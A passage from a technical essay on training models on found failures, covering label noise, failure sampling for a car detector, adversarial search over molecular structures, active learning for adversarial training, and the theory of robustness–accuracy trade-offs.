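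A simulator's errors are systematic. In *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026) used a different approximation for carbon than for silicon and salt because the standard ones miss the binding between layers of graphite. A surrogate trained on labels from the wrong approximation would learn the same error, and more labels from that simulator would not reveal it.

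A renderer labels its own scenes exactly, but it cannot label a photograph that it did not make.

Human labels are least reliable on the inputs that a search tends to produce. In the MNIST study, everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 ordinary digits, but fewer than 70% of people agreed on more than a tenth of the digits with a few changed pixels.

Judge models are quick, and a majority vote can remove many of their errors. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same inputs, the error rate stays at 10%. For judges with similar training, the rate is probably between these figures.

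### Why label errors gather at failure points

A common way to collect failures from a labelled pool is to keep every example where the model's answer differs from the recorded label. This also keeps examples where the model is right and the label is wrong.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples has 2% label noise and a model gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong label.

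- Of the 9,800 correctly labelled examples, the model gets 5% wrong, so the filter keeps 490.
- All 200 mislabelled examples disagree with the model, so the filter keeps all of them.

Of the 690 examples in the filtered set, 29% are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the pool. This share grows as the model improves. If the model errs 1% of the time, the filter keeps 98 real failures and the same 200 mislabelled examples, so 67% of the set is mislabelled.

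Developers usually measure a model's error against the recorded labels, which makes the first figure too optimistic. If the 5% was measured this way, there are 500 disagreements, and 200 of them (40%) are label errors.

A search for the largest disagreement has the same weakness in a stronger form, because an oracle's worst mistakes produce very large disagreements. For example, a simulation that did not converge can look like a severe failure of the surrogate. Relabelling the selected examples is therefore a good use of labelling effort. In the first calculation, this means relabelling 690 examples instead of 10,000.

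### What correct labels do not fix

Recomputing the labels removes the conflict in the worked example, where the curve had to equal 1.00 at both 1.0 and 1.1. But clean error can still rise when every label is exact. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model of three inputs. The true weights are 2, 0 and 1, and the only ordinary training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). When the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct label, 2, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 1).

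The first weight has moved towards its true value, from 0 to 1, but the second has moved away from its true value. If the second input varies much more than the first in ordinary data, the error on that data rises. For example, with uncorrelated inputs whose average squares are 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 4 to 11. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that such a rise cannot happen in this setting if ordinary inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training examples together cover every direction.

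Targeted data also changes which inputs the model sees most often. Wang and colleagues labelled all their structures with quantum-mechanical calculations, but chose them for variety. On ordinary carbon structures near equilibrium, their model predicted energies better than one trained on randomly sampled structures, but forces and stresses worse. They attribute the worse predictions to too many distorted structures in the training set. Replacing a fifth of the set with structures near equilibrium restored the lost accuracy. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, saw a similar effect on Burgers' equation, a standard fluid-flow test. When randomly altered inputs with simulated labels took up 60% of a fixed budget, clean error rose from 3.27% to 3.97%.

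The shift is not always harmful. In Wang and colleagues' tests on silicon and salt, the varied structures did at least as well as random ones on every measure. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias from choosing training points can hurt linear regression but help neural networks, where it discourages overfitting.

Limited capacity can also raise clean error. A straight line can pass exactly through the points of $x^2$ at 0.8 and 1.0. If the point at 1.1 is added with its true label, 1.21, the best-fitting line misses the value at 1.0 by 0.013. With the kept label, it would miss by 0.077. The correct label greatly reduces the error but can't eliminate it, because no straight line fits all three points. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains the accuracy losses of large image classifiers, which can fit even random labels. It is a more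 plausible cause of losses in small surrogates.

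## How failure points become a training set

A search can return thousands of correctly labelled failures that still make a poor training set. If most are near-copies of one scene, the model learns about that scene and little else. Training on extreme cases that never arise in use improves the model where it doesn't matter. Three studies, on road scenes, molecules and photographs, tested ways of choosing which inputs to keep.

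Redundant examples can make up most of a dataset. Chepkasov and colleagues describe an experiment by Podryabinkin and Shapeev on an interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Their program ran a new quantum-mechanical calculation whenever a simulation reached an arrangement that differed too much from the training set. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 on their scale cut the number of calculations from 3,712 to 397, yet the typical force error stayed at about 0.015 eV per ångström. The largest error rose at the highest threshold, so some of the omitted structures had mattered for rare cases.

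### Sampling road scenes

In their car-detector study, Dreossi and colleagues treat each rendered scene as a point with 14 coordinates. Four are choices from a list (the background and up to three car models), and the other ten are continuous, such as the brightness and each car's position on the road. The researchers measure the difference between two scenes by counting the list choices that differ and adding the straight-line distance between the continuous values. Two scenes that differed only in the position of one car were 0.48 apart, and two that differed only in the background and one car model were 2.0 apart.

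They compared four ways of picking scenes to try on the detector.

- **Uniform sampling** gives every scene the same chance.
- **Halton sampling** follows a fixed sequence that fills gaps. In one dimension it can run 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so that each new point falls between earlier ones.
- **Cross-entropy sampling** draws a batch, shifts the sampling distribution towards the draws that worked best, and repeats. It gathers around failures it has already found.
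- **Distance-constrained sampling** is uniform, but drops any failure less than 0.5 from one already kept.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a later toolkit for the same kind of search, recommends building diverse sets of failures with samplers that ignore earlier results. Samplers that use feedback, such as cross-entropy, efficiently find similar failures.

Dreossi and colleagues trained the original detector on 1,500 random scenes, and it reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 others. They then collected 1,500 failures with each of the four samplers, added half to the training set and kept half for testing. The scores below are for an equal mixture of test failures from all four samplers.

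| Training data added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Uniform failures | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Halton failures | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Cross-entropy failures | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Distance-constrained failures | 76.7% | 88.2% |

Training on the cross-entropy failures raised recall by only 2 points, while training on the other three sets raised it by 12. The cross-entropy failures gave no clear advantage even on held-out failures of the same kind. There, the detector trained on them had higher precision than the one trained on uniform failures (61.4% against 58.9%) but lower recall (70.1% against 72.4%).

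Halton sampling did best overall, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to diversity, but it beat uniform sampling by less than 3 points in precision and by almost nothing in recall. The distance rule made no useful difference, probably because it is so loose. Any two scenes with different backgrounds or car models are at least 1 apart, so the rule can reject only near-copies, which random draws from such a large space seldom produce.

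### The error table

Dreossi and colleagues record each failure as a row in an error table, with a column for each feature of the scene. For categorical features such as car model, they count the combinations that recur. For numerical features, they use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures vary most.

In one table of 500 failures, the pattern that Dreossi and colleagues report as an explanation (a forest road, one white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera) appeared 13 times, or in less than 3% of the failures. The table also leaves out the scenes that the detector handled well, so a pattern may recur in it only because the sampler produces it often. The numerical analysis is even harder to interpret, because they first explain that a feature with a large weight has little effect on whether the detector fails, but then take large weights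 for car position, brightness and contrast as signs that the detector is sensitive to them.

The table still helped direct the search. In another set of failures, the most frequent cars were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, all unusual designs. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, all full of detail. Sampling only from the regions identified from the table produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 with uniform sampling and 96 with the distance rule.

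Halton sampling found 287 failures without any feedback, which would make the table's advantage quite small. That figure is puzzling because a Halton sequence covers the same space as uniform sampling, so it should find failures about equally often. Dreossi and colleagues also report that Halton sampling took 92 seconds on average to find a failure, compared with 30 seconds for uniform sampling.

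Retraining on 250 failures found with the table's help gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test set, about the same as retraining on 750 uniform failures. About 250 failures may have been enough even without the table, since 255 uniform failures did at least as well as 750 in the experiment described next.

### Three rounds of retraining

Dreossi and colleagues also ran the loop repeatedly with uniform sampling. In each round they tried adding failures equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set, and kept the best detector for the next round. Earlier failures stayed in the training data. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

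| Detector | Ordinary scenes | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| After round 1 (17% added) | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| After round 2 (50% added) | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 (17% added) | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

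Clean scores rose in every round. Among all twelve retrained detectors, including those not carried forward, clean precision never fell below 98.3% and clean recall never fell below its starting value. The failures and the ordinary test scenes came from the same renderer, so the targeted data was similar in kind to the test data.

Finding failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth search after more than 50. The growing search time shows how rare failures have become, but only among scenes that this renderer can draw. Dreossi and colleagues call it an informal measure of assurance. Precision on newly found failures fell from 69.6% to 59.2% and then 53.1%, so the remaining failures were not milder.

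The third round of training lost some of the gains on earlier failures. Precision on round 1 failures was 69.6% for the original detector and 86.5% after the second round. Third-round detectors given 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% new failures scored 71.1%, 83.8%, 72.7% and 75.1%, respectively. Part of the drop may be chance variation between training runs, because the scores did not change steadily with the amount of new data.

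The experiment lacks one important control, in which the same number of new random scenes are added without checking whether the detector fails on them. These scenes would have been easy to get, since uniform sampling discarded about 96 scenes for every failure it found in the original detector. By the third round the training set had grown by well over half, and extra data of any kind might have raised the clean scores. The cropped and blurred copies do not rule this out because they contain no new scenes.

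### Uncertain but plausible molecules

A road-scene renderer can draw only road scenes, but a program that may move atoms anywhere can produce structures that no real molecule would take up. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues therefore built plausibility into the search itself. Starting from a known structure $X$, their program looks for the displacement $\delta$ of the atoms that maximises

$$p(X_\delta)\,\sigma_F^2(X_\delta), \qquad \text{where} \quad p(X_\delta) = \frac{1}{Q}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar E(X_\delta)}{kT}\right)$$

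Here $X_\delta$ is the displaced structure and $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the forces that a committee of five networks predicts for it. A high variance usually means the structure is unlike anything in the networks' training data. The factor $p$ is the likelihood of the structure occurring at temperature $T$, estimated from the committee's average energy $\bar E$. Boltzmann's constant $k$ converts temperature into energy, and $Q$ is a normalising constant that does not change where the maximum lies.

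Without the likelihood, the search could move towards structures with overlapping atoms, where the networks may disagree widely but which no simulation would reach. In the ammonia experiment, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set $kT$ to 20 kcal/mol. A structure with an energy of 20 kcal/mol then has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and one with 100 kcal/mol has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. The search chooses the second structure over the first only if the committee's variance is at least 55 times as large there.

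This safeguard depends on the same networks whose errors the search is meant to find. In a one-dimensional test, the committee sometimes predicted low energies far from its data, where the true energy was very high. The likelihood then drew the search outwards, and only the fixed number of steps limited how far it went.

Searches from different starting structures often climb to the same peak, so the method can also remove duplicates before anyone pays for labels.

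1. Measure how far apart the atoms of each pair of structures are, as a root-mean-square distance.
2. Group structures that lie within a chosen threshold of each other. With a threshold of 0.02, points at 0.61 and 0.62 would merge and a point at 0.90 would stay separate.
3. Discard any structure on which the committee disagrees no more than it does on most of its training data. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set this limit at the 80th percentile of the training variances.

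Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues used these steps on a toy problem, the two-basin energy surface $E = 10x^4 - 10x^2 + 2x + 4y^2$. All the starting data lay in the deeper basin, near $x = -0.75$, and the first committee predicted no other basin. The search moved into the uncertain region and found the second basin, and later committees reproduced both basins and the barrier between them. As a control, they moved known points at random. Over more than 100 runs, the random method collected more data, but its median final error was two to three times as high. The median energy of its points was ten times as high, so many of them lay where accuracy matters little.

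### Ammonia and a larger molecule

An ammonia molecule can invert, like an umbrella turning inside out, when its nitrogen atom passes through the plane of the three hydrogens. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues started with 78 slightly distorted structures and added 30 more per round, generated by adversarial attacks and labeled with quantum-mechanical calculations. The first committee of models underestimated the energy barrier to inversion by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round of attacks, the error was below 0.25 kcal/mol, although nobody had added structures along the inversion path by hand. A committee trained on random distortions overestimated the barrier.

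The random distortions made poor training sets. Shifts of up to 0.1 ångström gave near-copies of the starting structures, while shifts of up to 0.3 ångström gave several structures of very high energy. The more atoms a structure has, the harder it is to find a shift size that avoids both problems.

A better test of a potential is whether it can run a simulation without the molecule flying apart or its atoms colliding. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues ran 600 short simulations with each committee, at temperatures from 500 to 1,000 kelvin. None of the first committee's simulations were stable. After two rounds of attacks, 83% of the third committee's were, compared with 63% for the committee trained on random distortions. The comparison may favour the attacks, because two rounds supplied 60 structures, while the method description lists only 30 random ones at the 0.3 ångström setting. The random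 structures were slightly more useful at very high energies, which ordinary simulations do not reach.

For alanine dipeptide, a larger and more flexible molecule, training on near-copies of existing structures helped little. When the search could move every atom separately, the attacked structures stayed close to their starting shapes, because folding the molecule requires whole groups of atoms to turn together. Three rounds of these attacks enlarged the training set of 10,000 structures by about 20% without making simulations more stable. Searching over two bond-rotation angles instead made simulations more stable with only 50 attacks per round. Once those rotations had widened the range of shapes, adding attacks on separate atoms kept simulations stable for much longer.

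Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues discarded rotated structures with very high energies because these structures interfered with training. The resulting committee could not run stable simulations that started from the excluded region. This is acceptable if real simulations never enter that region, but filtering the training data does not show whether they do.

### Aiming for moderate errors

Maximising disagreement leads the search to structures where disagreement predicts the real error poorly. In *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) instead search for structures with a chosen error. They compare the committee's disagreement $\hat\sigma$ with its actual errors on known structures and fit a correction, $\sigma_{\text{cal}} = a\hat\sigma^{\,b}$. The search then minimises $(\sigma_{\text{cal}} - \delta)^2$, where $\delta$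 is now the target error.

In a test on liquid water, using uncorrected disagreement produced structures with about twice the intended error. With the correction, errors were close to the target up to about 200 meV per ångström but overshot higher targets, because there were few large errors to fit the correction to. Cezar and colleagues also discard structures with atoms less than 0.75 ångström apart or with very large forces.

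Cezar and colleagues started from a single structure of 64 water molecules. The Allegro network gave stable simulations after about 80 training structures. DeePMD needed about 350 with a target of 100 meV per ångström but only 220 with a target of 200 meV per ångström, so a less accurate network may benefit from harder examples. Error on undistorted water also fell, though almost any new data should help a model that starts with one example. They compare their totals with the thousands of structures used in earlier papers on other descriptions of water, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction comes from the search.

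Researchers can also use disagreement to select from existing data, which avoids implausible structures if the data is sound. In *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025) gave one network several output modules and used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. They used this measure to cut the training set of a foundation model, a general-purpose potential, to 5% of its original size without a substantial loss of accuracy.

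Choosing structures by uncertainty alone remains risky. Chepkasov and colleagues report that rules based only on how informative a structure is have picked extreme or distorted ones, and that random sampling has beaten active learning in at least one case. They also describe a rule by Kang and co-workers that favours uncertain structures but penalises implausibly high energies. Kang's group had found that potentials for about 9% of 112 materials got rare events badly wrong despite very small test errors. One potential missed a stable defect state, and another predicted a state that does not exist. Adding about 300 calculations chosen by the rule corrected both.

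### Choosing photographs for adversarial training

In the study by Guo and colleagues, the candidates were real images, so plausibility was not a problem. They asked which images to label and attack when there is no budget to label them all. They compared random choice with ten rules that seek informative images. One of these rules takes the images with the highest entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

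where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two classes. Another rule, DFAL, takes the images whose predicted class changes under the smallest attack, and a third, core-set, takes those least like the images already labelled.

Guo and colleagues trained 15,105 networks on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). Each run began with 200 or 1,000 labelled images and added 200 or 500 at a time. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, after the last images had been added. The last column shows results for the rule they designed themselves.

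| Dataset and network | Random | Highest entropy | DFAL | Density-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.3 / 63.9 | 98.5 / 51.9 | 98.4 / 52.5 | 98.6 / 67.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 72.6 / 31.9 | 64.4 / 18.7 | 72.4 / 18.1 | 73.8 / 33.8 |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 81.3 / 28.2 | 71.0 / 21.6 | 81.8 / 23.2 | 81.4 / 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 70.0 / 35.7 | 66.7 / 29.4 | 78.1 / 35.5 | 69.4 / 35.3 |
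| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 75.3 / 37.4 | 71.7 / 32.0 | 81.1 / 36.9 | 75.0 / 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 73.3 / 36.8 | 71.8 / 32.2 | 74.5 / 33.7 | 74.7 / 37.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest entropy lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 13 points compared with random choice, and lowered clean accuracy in five of the six cases. In ordinary training, without attacks, the same rule gave higher clean accuracy than random choice in all six, so a rule that works for one kind of training can fail for the other.

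On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, choosing examples with DFAL rather than at random lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point and raised clean accuracy by 8 and 6 points. A developer who cares about both kinds of accuracy might well prefer DFAL.

To explain why all ten rules gave lower robust accuracy than random choice, Guo and colleagues measured how unrepresentative each rule's choices were by comparing a histogram of the selected images' entropy with one for the whole pool. On the house numbers, a larger difference went with lower robust accuracy. The correlation averaged −0.65 over 18 stages of training and was −0.84 at its strongest. A plausible mechanism is that a set of borderline images gives the network too few typical examples of each class, and most test images are typical. But each correlation rests on 11 rules, several of which are close variants of one another, so it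 is only moderate evidence that unrepresentative choices lower robust accuracy.

### The density-based rule

The rule that Guo and colleagues designed divides the range of entropy into 50 intervals and draws from each at random. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *DRE*, the journal version of the study, give the number to draw from interval $j$ as

$$n_j = n \times P_j$$

where $n$ is the total number to select and $P_j$ is the share of the pool in that interval. If 60% of the pool has low entropy, 30% medium and 10% high, a selection of 200 images contains 120, 60 and 20.

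This rule beat random choice on robust accuracy in five of the six cases, by 3.84 points on MNIST and by between 1 and 2 points in the other four. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, it did 0.39 points worse than random choice. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of random choice in all six cases.

The size of the gain is surprising, because random selection already matches the pool on average. In the example above, it would usually pick between 16 and 24 high-entropy images instead of exactly 20. Removing such a small fluctuation should not matter much.

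A second experiment raises the same doubt. Guo and colleagues used each rule to choose up to 10% of the test images, attacked those images and retrained networks that had already been trained. On Fashion-MNIST with 4% of the images, the density-based rule had the highest robust accuracy, 36.6%, and random choice had the lowest, 28.4%. These two rules select sets of nearly the same composition, so their results should not be the furthest apart. The case against choosing only uncertain images is therefore stronger than the case for this remedy.

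Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2023) report gains from borderline images in *Boosting Adversarial Training in Safety-Critical Systems Through Boundary Data Selection*. They keep only the images whose predicted label a one-step attack can change, and train on both the original and attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, this beat two other rules for finding borderline images by up to 7 points of robust accuracy. They did not compare it with a random selection of the same size, which did better than Guo's ten rules. They also measured robust accuracy with simpler attacks than AutoAttack.

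### Diversity and plausibility

In all three studies, the inputs with the highest failure or uncertainty scores made a poor training set by themselves. Each study had to guard against near-copies and implausible inputs, but in a different way. The renderer kept road scenes plausible, so Dreossi and colleagues only had to add variety. Guo and colleagues drew from real photographs and had to avoid distorting the proportions. Nothing similar kept atomic arrangements plausible, so Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues needed both a likelihood term and a way to spread the search.

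This may also explain why random choice did well in two studies and badly in the third. Failures found by uniform sampling improved the car detector nearly as much as any others, and choosing photographs at random worked better than ten more sophisticated rules. Every candidate in those two studies was a reasonable input. In the third study, a directed search was clearly better, because moving atoms at random mostly produces either copies of the original structure or broken ones.

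The studies disagree on what a diverse set should look like. Halton sampling spreads scenes evenly over the whole space, whether or not they are common, while the density-based rule copies the proportions of the pool. A rule by Sharma and Sanvito, which Chepkasov and colleagues describe, goes further towards even coverage. It sorts bond lengths, angles and other features of a structure into bins and accepts a new structure only if it fills an empty bin. Potentials trained on a few hundred structures chosen this way ran stably at 1,000 kelvin for two porous materials. Even coverage suits a simulation that one rare structure can ruin. Copying the pool's proportions is safer for average accuracy on ordinary inputs, if the pool resembles the inputs the model will receive in use.

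## Why training on failures can lower clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points in the work of Mądry and colleagues, but the car detector of Dreossi and colleagues got better at ordinary scenes when it was trained on its failures. There are four competing explanations for the loss: the data may force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, the training set may be too small, the training method may fail to find a classifier that is good at both, or the targeted data may make the training set less like ordinary inputs. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so a developer needs to know which one applies.

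### A conflict in the data

Some features predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small example around this. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

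Suppose that $p$ is 0.95, $\eta$ is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. One weak feature barely helps predict the label, because its mean is ±0.03 and its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the average. An attacker who may move each feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1.

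No classifier can avoid this problem. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct reliable feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. These inputs look just like the 5% of ordinary inputs from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

Now suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs. Even if all its errors fall within that 5%, it gives the answer that an attacked input needs on only a fifth of them. A fifth of 95% is 19%, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ satisfies

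$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The cap is 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. A classifier can reach 95% clean accuracy by using only the reliable feature. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the cap from 19% to 95%. More data would not help, since the bound applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for simplified transformers on data drawn from Gaussian clusters. Outside one special case, the transformers' clean error stays a fixed amount above the minimum even with unlimited data.

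The bound depends on an attack strong enough to make an input look like it belongs to the other class. Someone who knew the distribution would give most attacked inputs in this example the opposite label, so the conflict comes partly from keeping the original label. Raghunathan and colleagues object that image attacks are different because people cannot see the changes, so humans are already both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. A network that stopped using those features would lose some accuracy, even if a perfect classifier existed.

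The conflict can be small when attacks are weak. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the class boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the best clean one. If classifiers can take any shape and the balance between the classes changes steadily across the boundary, the two boundaries differ by at most a constant multiple of the attack limit $\epsilon$ when the clean boundary is smooth, and of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when it has corners. They describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a limit on linear classifiers, but that bound covers every classifier. The example falls outside their theorem because its reliable feature jumps between two values.

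Their guarantee may also mean little for photographs. In the smooth case, the multiple grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and multiplying that by a limit of 8/255 gives about 96, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The version for finite data needs up to $1/\epsilon^{3d}$ examples, which is $10^{30}$ for ten inputs and a limit of 0.1.

### Too little data

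A robust classifier may exist but take more examples to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes whose features have opposite means and the same random noise.

For example, suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 depending on the class and noise with a standard deviation of 6. A simple classifier takes one labelled example and uses its values as weights. Its score on a new input averages 10,000 toward the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so it is right more than 99% of the time. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new input, so their products mostly cancel when summed.

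An attacker can exploit the noise in every weight at once. Moving each feature by 0.25 shifts the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × the average size of a weight. With one example, that size is about 4.9, mostly because of noise. The shift is then about 12,000, and the classifier gets most attacked inputs wrong. Averaging 36 examples cuts the noise in the weights to 1 and their average size to about 1.2. This reduces the shift to about 2,900, and the classifier almost never fails.

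For a fixed attack limit, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning algorithm can do much better on this data. The gap depends on the kind of data. When every feature is either 1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered value back to 1 or −1 and needs no extra examples. MNIST is close to this case because its pixels are nearly black or white.

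This result explains low robust accuracy better than it explains a loss of clean accuracy. The classifier that averages 36 examples does well on both measures, so the argument doesn't show that clean accuracy must fall. Raghunathan and colleagues show how extra training data can worsen clean performance, using the linear regression described earlier, in which adding a correctly labelled point raised clean error from 4 to 11.

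In that example the true weights were (2, 0, 1), and training on the single ordinary point gave (0, 0, 1). The missing part, (2, 0, 0), is the sum of

$$v = (1, 1, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = (1, -1, 0)$$

The extra input, (1, 1, 0), teaches the model $v$ and leaves $w$ unlearned. Before that, the second entries of $v$ and $w$ cancelled, so the second weight happened to be exactly right. Learning $v$ alone destroys the cancellation. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that clean error always falls by

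$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the average squares and products of the ordinary inputs. With average squares of 1 and 10 for the first two inputs, the first term is 11 and the second is −18. The total is −7, which means that clean error rises by 7. For these true weights, it rises whenever the average square of the second input is more than three times that of the first.

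The same thing can happen when fitting a curve. Raghunathan and colleagues fit a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase, which is the true function. A straight line through the points follows the overall slope well. Adding correctly labelled neighbours of each point forces the curve to be flat there, like the steps, and it then swings far from the staircase where data is scarce. Enough data would constrain the curve everywhere, so this kind of loss shrinks as the training set grows.

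### Robust self-training

If training on failures lowers clean accuracy because it picks the wrong model among the many that fit the training data, unlabelled data can help it pick a better one. Robust self-training uses unlabelled data this way, in three steps.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of ordinary, unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with one loss for wrong answers and another for answers that an attack can change.

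The linear regression shows why this works. The extra point requires the first two weights to add up to 2. Ordinary training picks the smallest such weights, 1 and 1. Robust self-training instead picks the weights whose predictions on ordinary inputs stay closest to the first model's. Because the second input varies more, changing its weight would alter those predictions more, so the method mostly changes the first weight. The weights end up at about 1.82 and 0.18, and clean error falls to 0.36, less than a tenth of the first model's.

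Some of the first model's labels are wrong, but they do no harm here because the true weights also satisfy the new requirement. Moving a point to the nearest one that satisfies a linear requirement never moves it farther from any other point that satisfies it. Raghunathan and colleagues use this to prove that, in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the first model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, which shows how much each input varies.

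Neural networks get only part of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, adding robust self-training to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% without the unlabelled photographs and 96.4% with them, so robust self-training was still 4.6 points behind when both methods used the same data. Both loss terms in step 3 matter, since a method that only penalised unstable answers on the unlabelled photographs had a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

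Unlabelled inputs are also useful for training stability, which means that an attack does not change the model's prediction. A developer can train for this without knowing the right answer. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) separates the expected robust loss into an accuracy part and a stability part. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar split to design a training loss.

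### A weakness in the training method

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image data contains no real conflict between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair of training images from different classes.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Closest pair from different classes |
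|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the closest two images from different classes in every dataset are more than twice the attack limit apart. An attack therefore cannot move an image even halfway to one from another class.

A classifier can therefore be good at both tasks by measuring the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picking the closest class. If the classes are as far apart as the CIFAR-10 images, a photograph is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. After an attack, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still picks the same class.

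This classifier needs a complete list of what can belong to each class, which no training set provides. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole classes, and the classes may be much closer together. No two MNIST digits from different classes are within 0.737 of each other, yet Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.3 and changed how people labelled 21% of them. Those relabelled digits belong to the new class but happen not to be in the dataset. Samples in a space of 3,072 dimensions are likely to be far apart whatever their classes.

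Even if the classes are well separated, the right classifier may be too complicated for a network of practical size. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network with roughly as many weights as there are numbers in the training set can classify every training example correctly under attack. To do the same on new inputs, a network may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. This is a worst case, and real images may be easier. If the data varies in only a few directions, the exponent depends on the number of those directions instead. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) reduces the size needed by also assuming that the true classifier is smooth and confident.

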